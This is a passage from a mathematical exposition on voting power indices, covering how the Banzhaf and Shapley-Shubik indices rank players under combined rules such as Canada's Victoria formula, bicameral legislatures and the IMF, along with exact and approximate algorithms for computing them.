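| 5 | 3 | 6 | 1/504 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2/504 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 7/504 |
| Total number | 8 | 9 | |
| Total weight | 18/504 | 12/504 | |

The Banzhaf index counts every separating coalition equally. The Atlantic province has nine and the prairie province has eight, so the Atlantic province leads by two swings. In a game with n players, the Shapley-Shubik index weights a separating coalition of t players by t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!. With ten players, a coalition of seven therefore counts seven times as much as a coalition of five. The prairie province's single coalition of seven outweighs the Atlantic province's advantage among the coalitions of five, and the prairie province leads by 6/504, or 1.19 percentage points.

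We can also see the reversal in terms of how provinces vote. If every province says yes with the same probability p, a prairie province decides the result with probability

$$p^2 \cdot p(1-p) \cdot \Pr(\text{at least two of four Atlantic provinces say yes})$$

and an Atlantic province with probability

$$p^2 \cdot 3p(1-p)^2 \cdot \Pr(\text{the west meets its condition})$$

If each province supports a proposal with probability p = 0.5, as the Banzhaf index assumes, a prairie province's vote is decisive 4.3% of the time and an Atlantic province's 4.7%. At p = 0.8 the figures are 10.0% and 5.5%. When a proposal is popular, at least two of the other three Atlantic provinces usually support it, so one more makes no difference. The Atlantic province is more likely to be decisive only when p is below about 0.57, and at very low values of p neither is decisive often, because Ontario and Quebec are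 unlikely to both support the proposal. The Shapley-Shubik index averages over all values of p, so it ranks the prairie province higher.

Ontario and Quebec are in every winning coalition. Dropping both from the game leaves the swing counts at 24 for an Atlantic province and 22 for a prairie province. Their presence does affect the Shapley-Shubik index, because it adds two members to every swing coalition. The ratio of a prairie province's index to an Atlantic province's is 1.13 without them (10.5% to 9.3%) and 1.40 with them. It rises to about 1.54 if we also include Parliament as an eleventh player with a veto, as the charter's text suggests.

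The formula never came into force. The Quebec Cabinet rejected the charter despite the premiers' agreement, and Prime Minister Trudeau failed to revive the formula in 1975 and 1977 (Dupras, *The Constitution of Canada*, 1992). The procedure that Canada adopted in 1982 requires seven provinces with at least half the population. This is also a combined rule, with one vote per province in one list and populations in the other. A more populous province can always replace a less populous one, so the rule is complete and the two indices rank the provinces alike. However, the Government of Canada's *Act respecting constitutional amendments (regional veto)* later obliged Parliament to obtain the consent of Quebec, Ontario, British Columbia, two Atlantic provinces and two Prairie provinces. Those regional conditions make some provinces incomparable again, such as Nova Scotia and Manitoba, because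 Nova Scotia can supply a missing Atlantic vote and Manitoba a missing Prairie one.

### Counting swings by size

Comparing two players under a combined rule doesn't require choosing an index if one has at least as many swings as the other at every coalition size. Here are each player's swings under the Victoria formula, counted by the number of provinces already in the coalition.

| Province | Size 5 | Size 6 | Size 7 | Size 8 | All |
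|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie | 6 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 22 |
| Atlantic | 9 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| Weight of each swing, Banzhaf | 1/512 | 1/512 | 1/512 | 1/512 | |
| Weight of each swing, Shapley-Shubik | 1/1260 | 1/840 | 1/360 | 1/90 | |

Since the weights in a semivalue cannot be negative, a player who leads or ties at every size has at least as high a value under every semivalue. *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (Powers, 2019) also gives the converse. If one player leads at some size and the other at a different size, then some semivalue ranks the first player higher and another ranks the second player higher. Putting all the weight on a size at which a player leads gives a semivalue that ranks that player higher.

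Under the Victoria formula the Atlantic province leads at sizes 5 and 6, and the prairie province at sizes 7 and 8. Writing p₅ to p₈ for the weights, the prairie province is ahead exactly when

$$2p_7 + p_8 > 3p_5 + 2p_6$$

The Banzhaf index weights all coalitions equally, so the left side is 3/512 and the right side is 5/512. With the Shapley-Shubik weights, the left side is larger, at 42/2520 compared with 12/2520. Merlin and colleagues also construct a semivalue that gives the two provinces exactly equal values.

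The test uses only the number of swings at each coalition size, which is already needed to compute the Shapley-Shubik index. If one player leads at some sizes and ties at the rest, a report can say without qualification that this player has more power, as measured by semivalues. If the counts are identical, every semivalue gives a tie. If each player leads at some sizes, a report should give both indices and explain which sizes favour which player.

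Freixas calls a game weakly complete if this comparison by size can rank every pair of players. Every complete game is weakly complete, because separating coalitions add swings only for the more influential player, but some weakly complete games are not complete. In Freixas's example with five players, the minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5}. Players 2 and 4 are incomparable, since 2 wins with {1, 3} and 4 wins with {1, 5}. They still tie under every semivalue, because each has one swing of size 2 and two of size 3. Player 1 has more swings than either of them at each size from 2 to 4.

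The test can fail to rank two players on whom the two indices agree. Freixas gives a game with ten players in three groups, in which each member of the first group has 167 swings and each member of the second has 131. Members of the first group have more swings at every coalition size except 3, where they have 7 and members of the second have 10. Both indices rank the first group higher, although a semivalue that counted only swings of size 3 would rank the second higher. *On ordinal equivalence of the Shapley and Banzhaf values for cooperative games* (2010) introduces two further classes, semicoherent and coherent games. According to *A Three-Dimensional Voting System in Hong Kong* (2014), the two indices also rank players in the same order in these games, but that study required the ratio of the government's power to an elected member's, which agreement on the order does not determine.

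The Johnston index requires a different condition because a player's credit for a coalition depends on the number of critical members, not the coalition's size. Freixas therefore counts the coalitions in which each player is critical and at most one member is critical, then at most two, and so on. A player whose count is at least as high as another's at every step has at least as high a Johnston value, because each critical member gets more credit when there are fewer of them. In weakly complete games, the Johnston index can rank players differently from the other two indices. All three give the same ranking in semicomplete games, which according to Freixas and colleagues include most real yes/no voting systems.

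### Legislatures with two chambers

A legislature in which a bill needs a majority in each of two chambers is never complete, unless a chamber is so small that the rule is trivial. A coalition one vote short in one chamber needs another member of that chamber, and a member of the other chamber cannot substitute. Still, Powers proves that a member of the smaller chamber usually leads at every coalition size.

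Suppose the smaller chamber has m members and needs q votes, and the larger has M members and needs Q. A member of the smaller chamber has a swing when exactly q − 1 colleagues are in the coalition along with at least Q members of the larger chamber. The number of such swings with r members of the larger chamber is

$$\binom{m-1}{q-1}\binom{M}{r}, \qquad r \ge Q$$

and the formula for a member of the larger chamber is the same with the chambers exchanged. Members of the smaller chamber have an advantage in large coalitions, because the larger chamber can supply more votes beyond its quota. In the smallest winning coalitions, which have exactly q and Q members, a given member of the smaller chamber appears in a fraction q/m of them and a given member of the larger one in a fraction Q/M. Powers shows that if q/m is greater than Q/M, the member of the smaller chamber leads at every size at which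 either has swings.

With simple majorities, the comparison depends on whether the chambers have odd or even numbers of members. A majority is a share of 1/2 + 1/(2m) in a chamber with an odd number m of members, and 1/2 + 1/M in a chamber with an even number M. The smaller chamber therefore has the higher share unless it has an odd number of members and the larger chamber has an even number that is at most twice as large.

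In this exceptional case the result depends on how far apart the chambers' sizes are. If the larger chamber has just one more member, its members have more swings at every coalition size. If it has exactly twice as many, members of the two chambers tie at the smallest coalition size and those of the smaller chamber lead at all the others. For chamber sizes in between, members of the larger chamber lead in small coalitions and members of the smaller chamber lead in large ones. Powers gives the example of chambers with 101 and 150 members, where members of the larger chamber have more swings only in coalitions of 126 or 127 other players. The Banzhaf index is about 3.7% for a member of the smaller chamber and 3.3% for a member of the larger. The Shapley-Shubik index must rank them in the same order, because among coalitions of more than half the players it gives more weight to the larger ones,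 where members of the smaller chamber have more swings.

Two chambers with 5 and 8 members are enough to make the indices disagree. The quotas are 3 and 5 votes.

| Size of swing | Member of the chamber of 5 | Member of the chamber of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 350 |
| 8 | 168 | 175 |
| 9 | 48 | 35 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 558 | 560 |
| Banzhaf, absolute | 0.1362 | 0.1367 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.083 | 0.073 |

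The Banzhaf index ranks the member of the larger chamber higher by two swings out of 4,096 coalitions, which is practically a tie. The Shapley-Shubik index ranks the member of the smaller chamber higher by about 12%. The indices disagree here even under an ordinary two-chamber rule with simple majorities, without the regional conditions of the Victoria formula.

Powers also studies the United States as a game with 537 players: the president, the vice president, 100 senators and 435 representatives. A bill passes with majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or with two thirds of both chambers without it. The vice president breaks ties in the Senate. The president leads every other player at every size at which the president has swings, and a senator likewise leads a representative. A senator leads or ties with the vice president at every size, because both can break a tie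 in the Senate but only the senator counts towards overriding a veto.

The vice president and a representative are the only kinds of player whose order depends on the semivalue. The vice president has more swings at most coalition sizes, but a representative has more at sizes 356 to 378, where the coalitions are mostly ones that override a veto. Both the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices put the vice president ahead, as Powers's theorem states, although the paper's concluding remarks reverse their order. If every player votes by tossing a fair coin, the president decides the result about 25% of the time, a senator and the vice president about 2.0% each, and a representative about 1.0%. A senator is ahead of the vice president, but by far too little to show in these figures, because coin tosses almost never produce a two-thirds majority in the House.

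Freixas classes the American federal system as semicomplete, which fits a model whose only players are the president, senators and representatives. If the vice president is also a player, the game is not even weakly complete, because the vice president ranks above a representative at some coalition sizes and below at others.

Senators also rank above representatives under the Senate's filibuster rule, which requires 60 votes for some bills. Powers shows that a senator leads for any Senate quota from 51 to 100, if the rest of the system stays the same. If the House raised its own quota to 401 of 435 while the Senate kept 51, representatives would lead senators at every coalition size. They would have a larger share of the influence, but the total would be much smaller. If everyone voted by tossing a coin, almost no bill would pass, and every player's absolute Banzhaf index would be close to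 zero.

### How often the rankings differ

Merlin and colleagues tested whether the Victoria formula was a rare exception by generating combined rules at random. Each rule combined two weighted games with the same players. The quota was half the votes in the first game and varied from 10% to 90% of the votes in the second. For each quota and each number of players from 7 to 11, they drew 500,000 rules, with every possible division of the votes equally likely. They counted a strong disagreement when the Shapley-Shubik index ranked some player strictly above another and the Banzhaf index ranked the two in the opposite order.

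| Quota in the second game | 7 players | 9 players | 11 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 32.6% | 56.0% |
| 55% | 4.3% | 31.5% | 57.2% |
| 70% | 1.7% | 22.2% | 46.6% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.7% |

Disagreements are rare when the second quota is very low or very high, because one of the two games then largely determines the outcome. They become more common as players are added. A second experiment drew a random number for each player and divided it by the total, which made the weights more equal. The highest rate for 11 players in that experiment was about 40%, even though it counted only rules that were not complete.

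These percentages are a poor guide to real voting rules, as Merlin and colleagues partly acknowledge. The program drew a player's weights in the two games independently, so someone with 44% of the votes in one game might have 1% in the other. This makes incomparable players about as common as they could plausibly be. In real institutions the two lists of weights are usually related, since a populous member state tends to have more votes under every criterion. If the lists agree completely, the indices never disagree.

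The measure also counts a whole rule as a disagreement if a single pair of players changes places. Some of the increase arises because an 11-player game has 55 pairs, compared with 21 in a 7-player game. In one of the 10-player games that the program found, the indices agree about the top four players and the bottom three. They differ only over a player with 11.8% and 4.9% of the votes in the two games, whom the Shapley-Shubik index ranks fifth and the Banzhaf index seventh. The simulation shows that reversals are easy to construct, but not how often they occur in practice.

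The indices can disagree much more in general cooperative games, where a coalition can earn any amount instead of just winning or losing. In *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices*, Saari and Sieberg (1999) found that the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings always agree with three players but can be exact opposites with more. They also showed that different indices can produce over a trillion different strict rankings in one 15-player game, which is more than three quarters of the roughly 1.3 trillion possible.

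Merlin and colleagues calculated how likely such disagreements are if coalitions of the same size earn the same amount apart from independent random noise. The difference between two players is a weighted sum of the noise terms for both indices, with different weights. When the noise is normally distributed, the chance that the two sums have opposite signs depends only on their correlation:

$$\Pr(\text{opposite order}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{2^{\,n-2}\,Z}}\right), \qquad Z=\sum_{t=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{t}^{-1}$$

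The probability that the indices rank a pair of players differently is zero for three players, matching Saari and Sieberg's result. It is about 10% for four players, 17% for five, 31% for eight and 43% for twelve, and it approaches one half as the number of players grows. In the limit, one index's ranking of a pair gives no information about the other's. Merlin and colleagues think this is probably an upper limit, since only noise distinguishes the players. Voting rules leave less room for disagreement, because a coalition can only win or lose, and adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. In Powers's model of the American system, semivalues that give every player some power rank the four kinds of player in only two orders, apart from ties.

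### Blocs and abstentions

The indices are also guaranteed to agree in weighted games only when players act separately and can only vote yes or no. If some players have agreed in advance to act together, the indices can rank players differently even with a single list of weights. The game theorist Guillermo Owen adapted both indices to this case. In his versions, the other blocs each vote as a unit, while the members of a player's own bloc are still free to join or not.

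Suppose that A and C form a bloc in the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. Their 50 votes are one short of a majority. B, with 20 votes, decides the result only when the bloc votes yes and D and E vote no, which is one of eight equally likely cases. C, with 15 votes, decides it in three of sixteen equally likely cases: when only A and D are also in favour, when only A and E are, and when B, D and E are in favour and A is not. Owen's Banzhaf index is therefore 0.125 for B and 0.1875 for C, although B has more votes and ranks higher when nobody forms a bloc. Owen's version of the Shapley-Shubik index also ranks C higher, with 5/24 for C and 1/12 for B.

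In *A note on the ordinal equivalence of power indices*, Courtin and Tchantcho (2015) extended the replacement test to games with such blocs. Their version can rank all the players if the underlying game is complete, but its ranking generally differs from those of Owen's two indices, even in weighted games. They prove that it agrees with Owen's Banzhaf index when all the blocs have the same number of members. With blocs of different sizes, the two indices and the test may therefore all rank the players differently.

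Abstention creates a different problem because a player can change a vote in more than one way. In the United Nations Security Council, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto in practice, so a permanent member can save a resolution by moving from no to abstaining. The same move by an elected member never matters. Moving from abstaining to yes can supply the ninth vote that a resolution needs, whether the member is permanent or elected. The permanent member therefore has more influence than the elected member through the first move and the same influence through the second. If an elected member's yes vote counted for more than a permanent member's, each would have more influence through one of the moves, and the two would be incomparable even though every vote had a fixed weight.

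*Voters' power in voting games with abstention* (Tchantcho, Diffo Lambo, Pongou and Mbama Engoulou, 2008) studies the influence relation, and whether power indices rank players the same way, when voters can abstain. *The influence relation for ternary voting games* (Parker, 2012) also studies the relation, and Momo Kenfack, Tchantcho and Tsague (2019) examine whether the Johnston, Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices agree in their rankings. *Power theories for multi-choice organizations and political rules* (2014) considers rules with more than three levels of approval. If members of a body often abstain, a yes/no model can misrepresent which members have more power, as well as how much more.

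## Computing the comparison exactly

We can compare two players in a weighted game by counting their separating coalitions, whose total weights run from q − wᵢ to q − wⱼ − 1, without computing either player's full index. Several methods do this count exactly, and which is fastest depends on the number of players, the number of digits in their weights and the number of quotas.

### Listing coalitions, whole or in halves

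The simplest program lists every coalition of the other players and tests whether adding i would make it win, and whether adding j would. In a game with 25 players there are 2²³ of these coalitions, about 8 million, which a computer checks quickly. The method works for any yes/no rule, with or without weights, and its simplicity makes it useful for checking more sophisticated programs. But each extra player doubles the work. *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games* (Uno, 2003) puts the limit for such methods at about 30 players in an hour of computing. A computer ten times as fast adds only three more.

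In a weighted game, a program can split the other players into two halves, list the total weight of every coalition within each half, and sort both lists. It then counts the pairs of totals, one from each list, whose sum falls in the required range. As the total from the first list rises, the matching stretch of the second list only moves down, so one pass through the lists is enough.

In [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], a coalition of the other players separates A from B if its total weight is between 16 and 30. Splitting these players into {C, D} and {E} gives totals of 0, 15, 15 and 30 for the first half and 0 and 15 for the second. The first half's 0 has no match, each 15 matches the second half's 15, and the 30 matches its 0, which gives three separating coalitions, as before.

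With 50 players, each half has 24 members and about 17 million totals, whereas a full listing has 281 trillion coalitions. Aziz and Paterson, in *Classification Of Computationally Tractable Weighted Voting Games*, credit the method to Klinz and Woeginger (2005), who calculate the indices for n players in a number of steps that grows at most in proportion to n²2ⁿᐟ². This number does not depend on the size of the weights, so the method suits a company whose shareholders have hundreds of millions of shares each. In 2008 Aziz and Paterson listed finding a faster exact method for arbitrary weights as an open problem.

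### Counting coalitions by total weight

When the weights are small whole numbers, many coalitions have the same total, so a program can record how many coalitions have each total instead of listing them. It starts with the empty coalition, whose total is 0, and adds players one at a time. A coalition with total x either leaves out the new player, in which case the earlier players make up x, or includes the new player, in which case they make up x − w. If T is the table before the program adds a player of weight w, the new table is

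$$T'(x) = T(x) + T(x - w)$$

To compare B and C, the other players are D and E with 15 votes each and A with 35.

| Players added so far | Total 0 | 15 | 30 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, E | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, E, A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The range for B and C, from 31 to 35, contains only the total 35, which one coalition has.

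Multiplying polynomials gives the same numbers. Each player contributes a factor 1 + xʷ, where 1 stands for staying out and xʷ for joining. The coefficient of xᵏ in the product is then the number of coalitions with total k. Mathematicians call such a polynomial a generating function. For A and B, the other three players give

$$(1+x^{15})^3 = 1 + 3x^{15} + 3x^{30} + x^{45}$$

The range from 16 to 30 contains only x³⁰, whose coefficient is 3. For B and C the product is

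$$(1+x^{35})(1+x^{15})^2 = 1 + 2x^{15} + x^{30} + x^{35} + 2x^{50} + x^{65}$$

with the same coefficients as the last row of the table.

Computing the Shapley-Shubik index also requires the size of each coalition, which a second variable, y, can record. In (1 + yx¹⁵)³, the term 3y²x³⁰ stands for three coalitions of two members each. A table then needs a separate row of counts for every size, which takes up to n times as much work.

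*Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) traces the use of generating functions to Mann and Shapley's 1962 study of the Electoral College. Storing only the nonzero terms saves time when the coalitions have few different total weights, which can happen even when the individual weights are enormous. Kurz sees no such benefit in real voting bodies, except tiny ones, because they have far fewer possible totals than coalitions and a plain table is enough.

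The table needs no entries above the top of the range. In the Electoral College of the 1990s, California had 54 votes, New York had 33, and the quota was 270, so a coalition of the other players that wins with California but not with New York has between 216 and 236 votes. The program adds the other 49 players to a table with 237 entries, which takes fewer than 12,000 additions. The index values that Matsui and Matsui report imply that about 21% of the 563 trillion coalitions of these players fall in the range.

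The best method depends on the game. The estimates below show roughly how many coalitions, totals or table entries each method must process to compare two large players under a simple majority.

| Voting body | Players | Total votes | Listing | Two halves | Counting by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral College, 1990s | 51 | 538 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁷ | 10⁴ |
| Company with a billion shares | 32 | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 7 × 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
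| International Monetary Fund, 2025 | 191 | 5 million | 8 × 10⁵⁶ | 6 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10⁸ |

### Calculating the index for every player

A report on a whole voting body usually gives an index for each player. Older table methods, such as the one in Matsui and Matsui's survey, count player i's swings by building a table for all the other players, then build a new table for the next player. Uno calculates that this takes O(n²q) steps for all players' Banzhaf indices and O(n³q) for their Shapley-Shubik indices.

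Uno saved a factor of n by reusing work. With the players in a fixed order, the program keeps one table for the players before i and another for those after. Any coalition without i can be split into a first part, from the players before i, and a second part, from those after. If the first part has z votes, the coalition is a swing for i when the second part has between q − wᵢ − z and q − 1 − z votes. Using running totals, the program counts the second parts in this range with one subtraction for each z. Computing the results for all players then takes about three times as long as it previously took for one, so the method is about 16 times as fast for 50 players.

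The algorithm in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) builds a single table for all the players and removes each player afterwards. Let G(k) be the number of coalitions with at most k votes. In the five-player game, G(50) = 19, G(30) = 8 and G(10) = 1. To count the coalitions without B that have at most 50 votes, we subtract from 19 the coalitions that contain B. In these, the other members have at most 30 votes, so by the same reasoning there are 8 − 1 = 7 of them, which leaves 12 coalitions without B. Of those 12, 7 have at most 30 votes and still lose when B joins with 20. The other 5 are B's swings.

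Removing a player of weight w this way takes about q/w steps, because the subtraction moves down the table w votes at a time. Players with the same weight have the same index, so the program does this only once for each weight. Even if every weight from 1 to q − 1 occurs, the total is about q log q steps.

Kakimura and Terai also save time in building the table. They use a technique by Jin and Wu that adds up the logarithms of the factors 1 + xʷ, which avoids multiplying in the factors one by one with a separate pass through the table for each player. The logarithm of 1 + xʷ has only about q/w terms below x to the power q, so the sum is quick to calculate. The program then turns the sum back into the product with the fast Fourier transform, which multiplies two polynomials of length q in about q log q steps instead of q².

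| Method | Banzhaf, all players | Shapley-Shubik, all players |
|---|---|---|
| A new table for each player, as in Matsui and Matsui | O(n²q) | O(n³q) |
| Uno (2003) | O(nq) | O(n²q) |
| Kakimura and Terai (2025) | O(n + q log q) | O(nq log q) |

All these bounds assume that a computer can add or multiply two numbers of n binary digits in one step. The counts can be as large as 2ⁿ, while an ordinary processor handles 64 digits at a time. Kakimura and Terai point out that including the extra time for arithmetic on long numbers multiplies the running time by n. As an alternative, they suggest running the algorithm several times, each time keeping only the remainders after division by a different prime, and then using the Chinese remainder theorem to recover the full numbers.

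The gain over Uno is largest for bodies with many members and few votes. For the International Monetary Fund, with 191 members and a simple majority of about 2.5 million votes, n is only about nine times log₂ q, and the overhead of the Fourier transform would offset part of that advantage.

The older approach is fast enough for most purposes. *Computing Power Indices for Weighted Voting Games via Dynamic Programming* (Staudacher, Kóczy and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIC, a free program that calculates twelve indices. On an ordinary computer, EPIC found the Banzhaf indices of 2,000 players with a quota of 100,000 in 33 seconds. The Shapley-Shubik indices of 600 players with the same quota took 35 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. EPIC rejects any quota q that is half the votes or less. Replacing q with (total votes − q + 1) solves this without changing any player's Banzhaf or Shapley-Shubik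 index.

### Rules with several quotas

If a proposal must meet several quotas, the table needs one dimension for each. The players may also be incomparable, so the program has to count separating coalitions in both directions. In the four-player game that combines [10; 10, 9, 1, 0] and [10; 9, 10, 0, 1], player 3 has one vote in the first list and player 4 has one in the second. Writing s for a vote in the first list and t for a vote in the second, we get

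$$(1+s)(1+t) = 1 + s + t + st$$

Player 1 wins with the coalitions t and st, and player 2 wins with s and st, so each player has one separating coalition in their favour.

Kurz notes that the size of such a table grows with the product of the quotas. Two lists with quotas in the millions require trillions of entries.

A decision diagram can be much smaller. It goes through the players in a fixed order, branches on each one's vote, and merges two branches whenever the remaining votes would lead to the same results from both. For Canada's Victoria formula, the order could be Ontario and Quebec, then the four Atlantic provinces, British Columbia and the three prairie provinces. Once Ontario and Quebec have agreed and two Atlantic provinces have voted, all that matters is whether none, one or both of those two said yes. The diagram distinguishes at most four situations at any stage, including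 certain defeat, although the ten provinces form 1,024 coalitions. As in a table, counting the routes to each situation gives the number of coalitions.

In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) used software based on a 2011 method by Bolus, which covers both single and combined rules. Petróczy also cites Wilms (2020), who found decision diagrams much faster than tables in some situations. A small diagram makes the counting easy, so decision diagrams cannot stay small for every list of weights unless P = NP.

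### Few distinct weights

If many players have the same weight, it is enough to choose how many of them join and multiply by the number of ways to choose them. In the game with one player of 7 votes, fourteen players of 1 vote and a quota of 11, a coalition that separates the large player from a small one must have between 4 and 9 votes. The other thirteen players all have one vote, so the number of such coalitions is

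$$\binom{13}{4} + \binom{13}{5} + \cdots + \binom{13}{9} = 7{,}436$$

The large player therefore has 14,872 more swings than a small one. Aziz and Paterson extend this to k different weights in O(nᵏ) time. The method is fast when k is small, even if the weights have many digits.

Exact computation is also easy when the weights are very uneven. In [22; 18, 9, 4, 2, 1], each player has more votes than all the lighter players together, so no two coalitions have the same total. Aziz and Paterson cite a method by Chakravarty, Goel and Sastry that finds all the Banzhaf indices of such a game in O(n) steps.

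### Why no method is fast for all weights

All these methods rely on something being small: the number of players, the quota, the diagram or the number of distinct weights. Prasad and Kelly proved in 1990 that calculating the Banzhaf index is #P-complete, and Deng and Papadimitriou proved the same for the Shapley-Shubik index in 1994. The game that tests whether a player with one vote is a dummy shows where the difficulty comes from. With any target t in place of half the total, it becomes

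$$[\,t+1;\; a_1, \dots, a_k, 1\,]$$

Multiplying the last player's Banzhaf index by 2ᵏ gives the number of subsets of a₁, …, aₖ that add up to exactly t. Counting those subsets is #P-complete.

The Shapley-Shubik index gives swings of different sizes different weights, so it does not reveal the count directly. A construction that Aziz and Paterson use for a related proof removes the obstacle by making all the swings the same size. Suppose that we want to know how many groups from the list 5, 3, 2 add up to 5. We replace each number with a pair of players: 11 and 11 + 5 = 16 votes, 33 and 33 + 3 = 36 votes, and 99 and 99 + 2 = 101 votes. Choosing the heavier player of a pair stands for including the number, and choosing the lighter one for leaving it out. The weights 11, 33 and 99 are far enough apart that a coalition can have a total from 143 to 153 only if it contains exactly one player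 from each pair. The target is 143 + 5 = 148, and the game is

$$[149;\; 101, 99, 36, 33, 16, 11, 1]$$

The player with one vote has two swings: the coalition with weights 99, 33 and 16, and the coalition with weights 101, 36 and 11. They represent the groups {5} and {3, 2}. Each coalition has three members and so adds 3! × 3!/7! = 1/140 to the player's Shapley-Shubik index, which is 2/140. A fast method for calculating the index would therefore give us a fast way to count the groups for any list.

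In the same game, each player has more votes than all the players two or more places below them combined. For example, 101 is more than 36 + 33 + 16 + 11 + 1 = 97. Aziz and Paterson prove that calculating the Banzhaf indices is NP-hard even for games that meet this condition, which is only slightly weaker than the one that makes the problem easy for uneven weights.

Comparing two players exactly is no easier than calculating one index, because in the construction with two large players, the difference between their indices equals the index of a one-vote player. With a quota of 149, a table gives the answer immediately. But a game with sixty players and eighteen-digit weights would require a table with about 10¹⁸ entries, or two lists of about a billion weight totals each.

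### Errors that create or hide a tie

An exact method can still give a wrong answer if the program or its input contains small errors. Ties are especially sensitive, because one miscounted coalition can create or remove a lead.

Uno's introduction requires more than q yes votes to win, while the definitions that follow require at least q. In the game [9; 8, 7, 2], all three players have equal power if a coalition needs at least 9 votes. If it needs more than 9, the players with 7 and 2 votes lose together, so the player with 8 votes has a veto.

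The formula for the Shapley-Shubik index that Kakimura and Terai quote has a similar slip. Its sum over coalition weights starts at q − w − 1 but should start at q − w, as it effectively does in the formula their algorithm uses. In the five-player game, the wrong limit gives 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.233 for each small player. The error can be found by adding up these values, which total 1.6 instead of 1.

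The Banzhaf index has no fixed sum, but the swing counts can still be checked, because in any game they are either all odd or all even. Aziz and Paterson's formula for games with one large player gives each small player in the fifteen-player game 1,001 swings and the large player 15,444. One number is odd and the other even, so at least one is wrong. The error is in the small player's count. A coalition of the large player and three other small players is one vote short of winning, but the formula uses four small players instead of three. The correct count is 572.

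Multiplying the quota and all the weights by the same number does not change the game, and dividing by a common factor makes the table shorter. Dividing [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] by 5 gives weights of 7, 4, 3, 3 and 3 and a quota of 10.2, which must be rounded up to 11. Rounding it down to 10 would let A and C win together. Rounding the weights is riskier. Dividing by 10 and rounding to whole numbers gives B and C 2 votes each, a tie that is not in the original game.

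Decimal fractions can cause errors even without deliberate rounding, because computers store most of them inexactly. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.7 comes out slightly below 0.8, so a program would wrongly count a coalition of players with 10% and 70% of the votes as missing an 80% quota. Entering whole numbers of votes avoids the problem.

A program that overwrites a single table must update it from the highest total to the lowest. In the other direction, it adds the same player repeatedly, so for A and B it would find six separating coalitions instead of three.

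With more than 64 players, the counts can exceed the largest whole number that a processor handles directly. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so subtracting two large counts can hide a small difference or produce a false one. A program can avoid this by using exact whole numbers and rounding only the final result. Published values are directly comparable only if they use the same divisor. Uno divides the number of swings by 2ⁿ, not 2ⁿ⁻¹, as do Kakimura and Terai, so their Banzhaf values are half the absolute index used here. A's value in the five-player game would be 11/32 instead of 11/16.

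### The International Monetary Fund

Exact methods can handle a voting body as large as the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In 2016, Kurz calculated both indices exactly for its 188 members, whereas earlier studies of the full Board had relied on approximations. Each country's votes depend mainly on its financial stake. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and some important ones need 85%.

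The members had 3,572,928 votes on the February 2016 list. For the 85% quota, Kurz's program started from the coalition of all members and removed members, so the table had to cover only the top 15% of totals. This took 0.67 seconds, while counting up from zero took 4.73 seconds. The Banzhaf indices of all members took less than 3 seconds on a laptop processor, and the Shapley-Shubik indices less than 7 minutes. To handle numbers of up to 188 binary digits, the program used remainders modulo three primes just below 2⁶³. Kurz estimated that the calculation for a fund with 1,000 members would take about 8 minutes for the Banzhaf index and 4 days for Shapley-Shubik.

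The 2016 figures are out of date, partly because some members had not yet paid for their increased stakes, which temporarily inflated the American share. Petróczy recalculated the Banzhaf indices in 2025 for 191 members, using the votes they held after the latest review. The figures below are percentages, and the Banzhaf values are normalised.

| List of votes | Member | Share of votes | Banzhaf, 50% quota | Banzhaf, 85% quota | Shapley-Shubik, 50% quota | Shapley-Shubik, 85% quota |
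|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | United States | 16.74 | 24.26 | 2.851 | 19.53 | 18.93 |
| July 2015 | Japan | 6.23 | 5.49 | 2.851 | 6.25 | 6.51 |
| February 2016 | United States | 23.26 | 45.41 | 3.198 | 29.31 | 20.55 |
| February 2016 | Japan | 8.66 | 4.10 | 3.198 | 8.37 | 10.26 |
| 2025 | United States | 16.49 | 23.26 | 2.91 | | |
| 2025 | Japan | 6.14 | 5.54 | 2.91 | | |

Under a simple majority, the United States now has about four times Japan's Banzhaf index, with less than three times as many votes.

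At 85%, the United States has a higher Banzhaf index than Japan, and the two appear to tie in all three lists only because of rounding. On the 2025 figures, the United States has a veto and Japan does not. The coalition of all the other members separates the two, because it has 93.9% of the votes if the United States joins but only 83.5% if Japan does.

The gap is tiny because, if every member tosses a coin, the yes votes almost never reach 85%. On the 2016 list, only about one coalition in 87,000 wins. All of these would lose without the United States, and nearly all would lose without Japan, because few could spare its votes. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, which gives more weight to very large coalitions, the United States has twice Japan's value in 2016 and almost three times in 2015.

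Kurz notes that such apparent ties result from rounding and names only one real tie, between France and the United Kingdom, which have equal votes. But other pairs on the 2015 list also have equal votes, such as Djibouti and Eritrea with 897 each. The list of votes is worth checking for equal weights before interpreting any computed difference. In 2025, France and the United Kingdom each have 203,003 votes, and the Marshall Islands and Palau have 1,501 each.

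## Estimating the comparison by sampling

The exact methods become impractical when a game has many players whose weights have many digits, or when a proposal must meet several large quotas at once. With sixty players and eighteen-digit weights, a table would be too large to build. Testing 20,000 random coalitions in the same game takes about a million additions and estimates the difference between two players' Banzhaf indices to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

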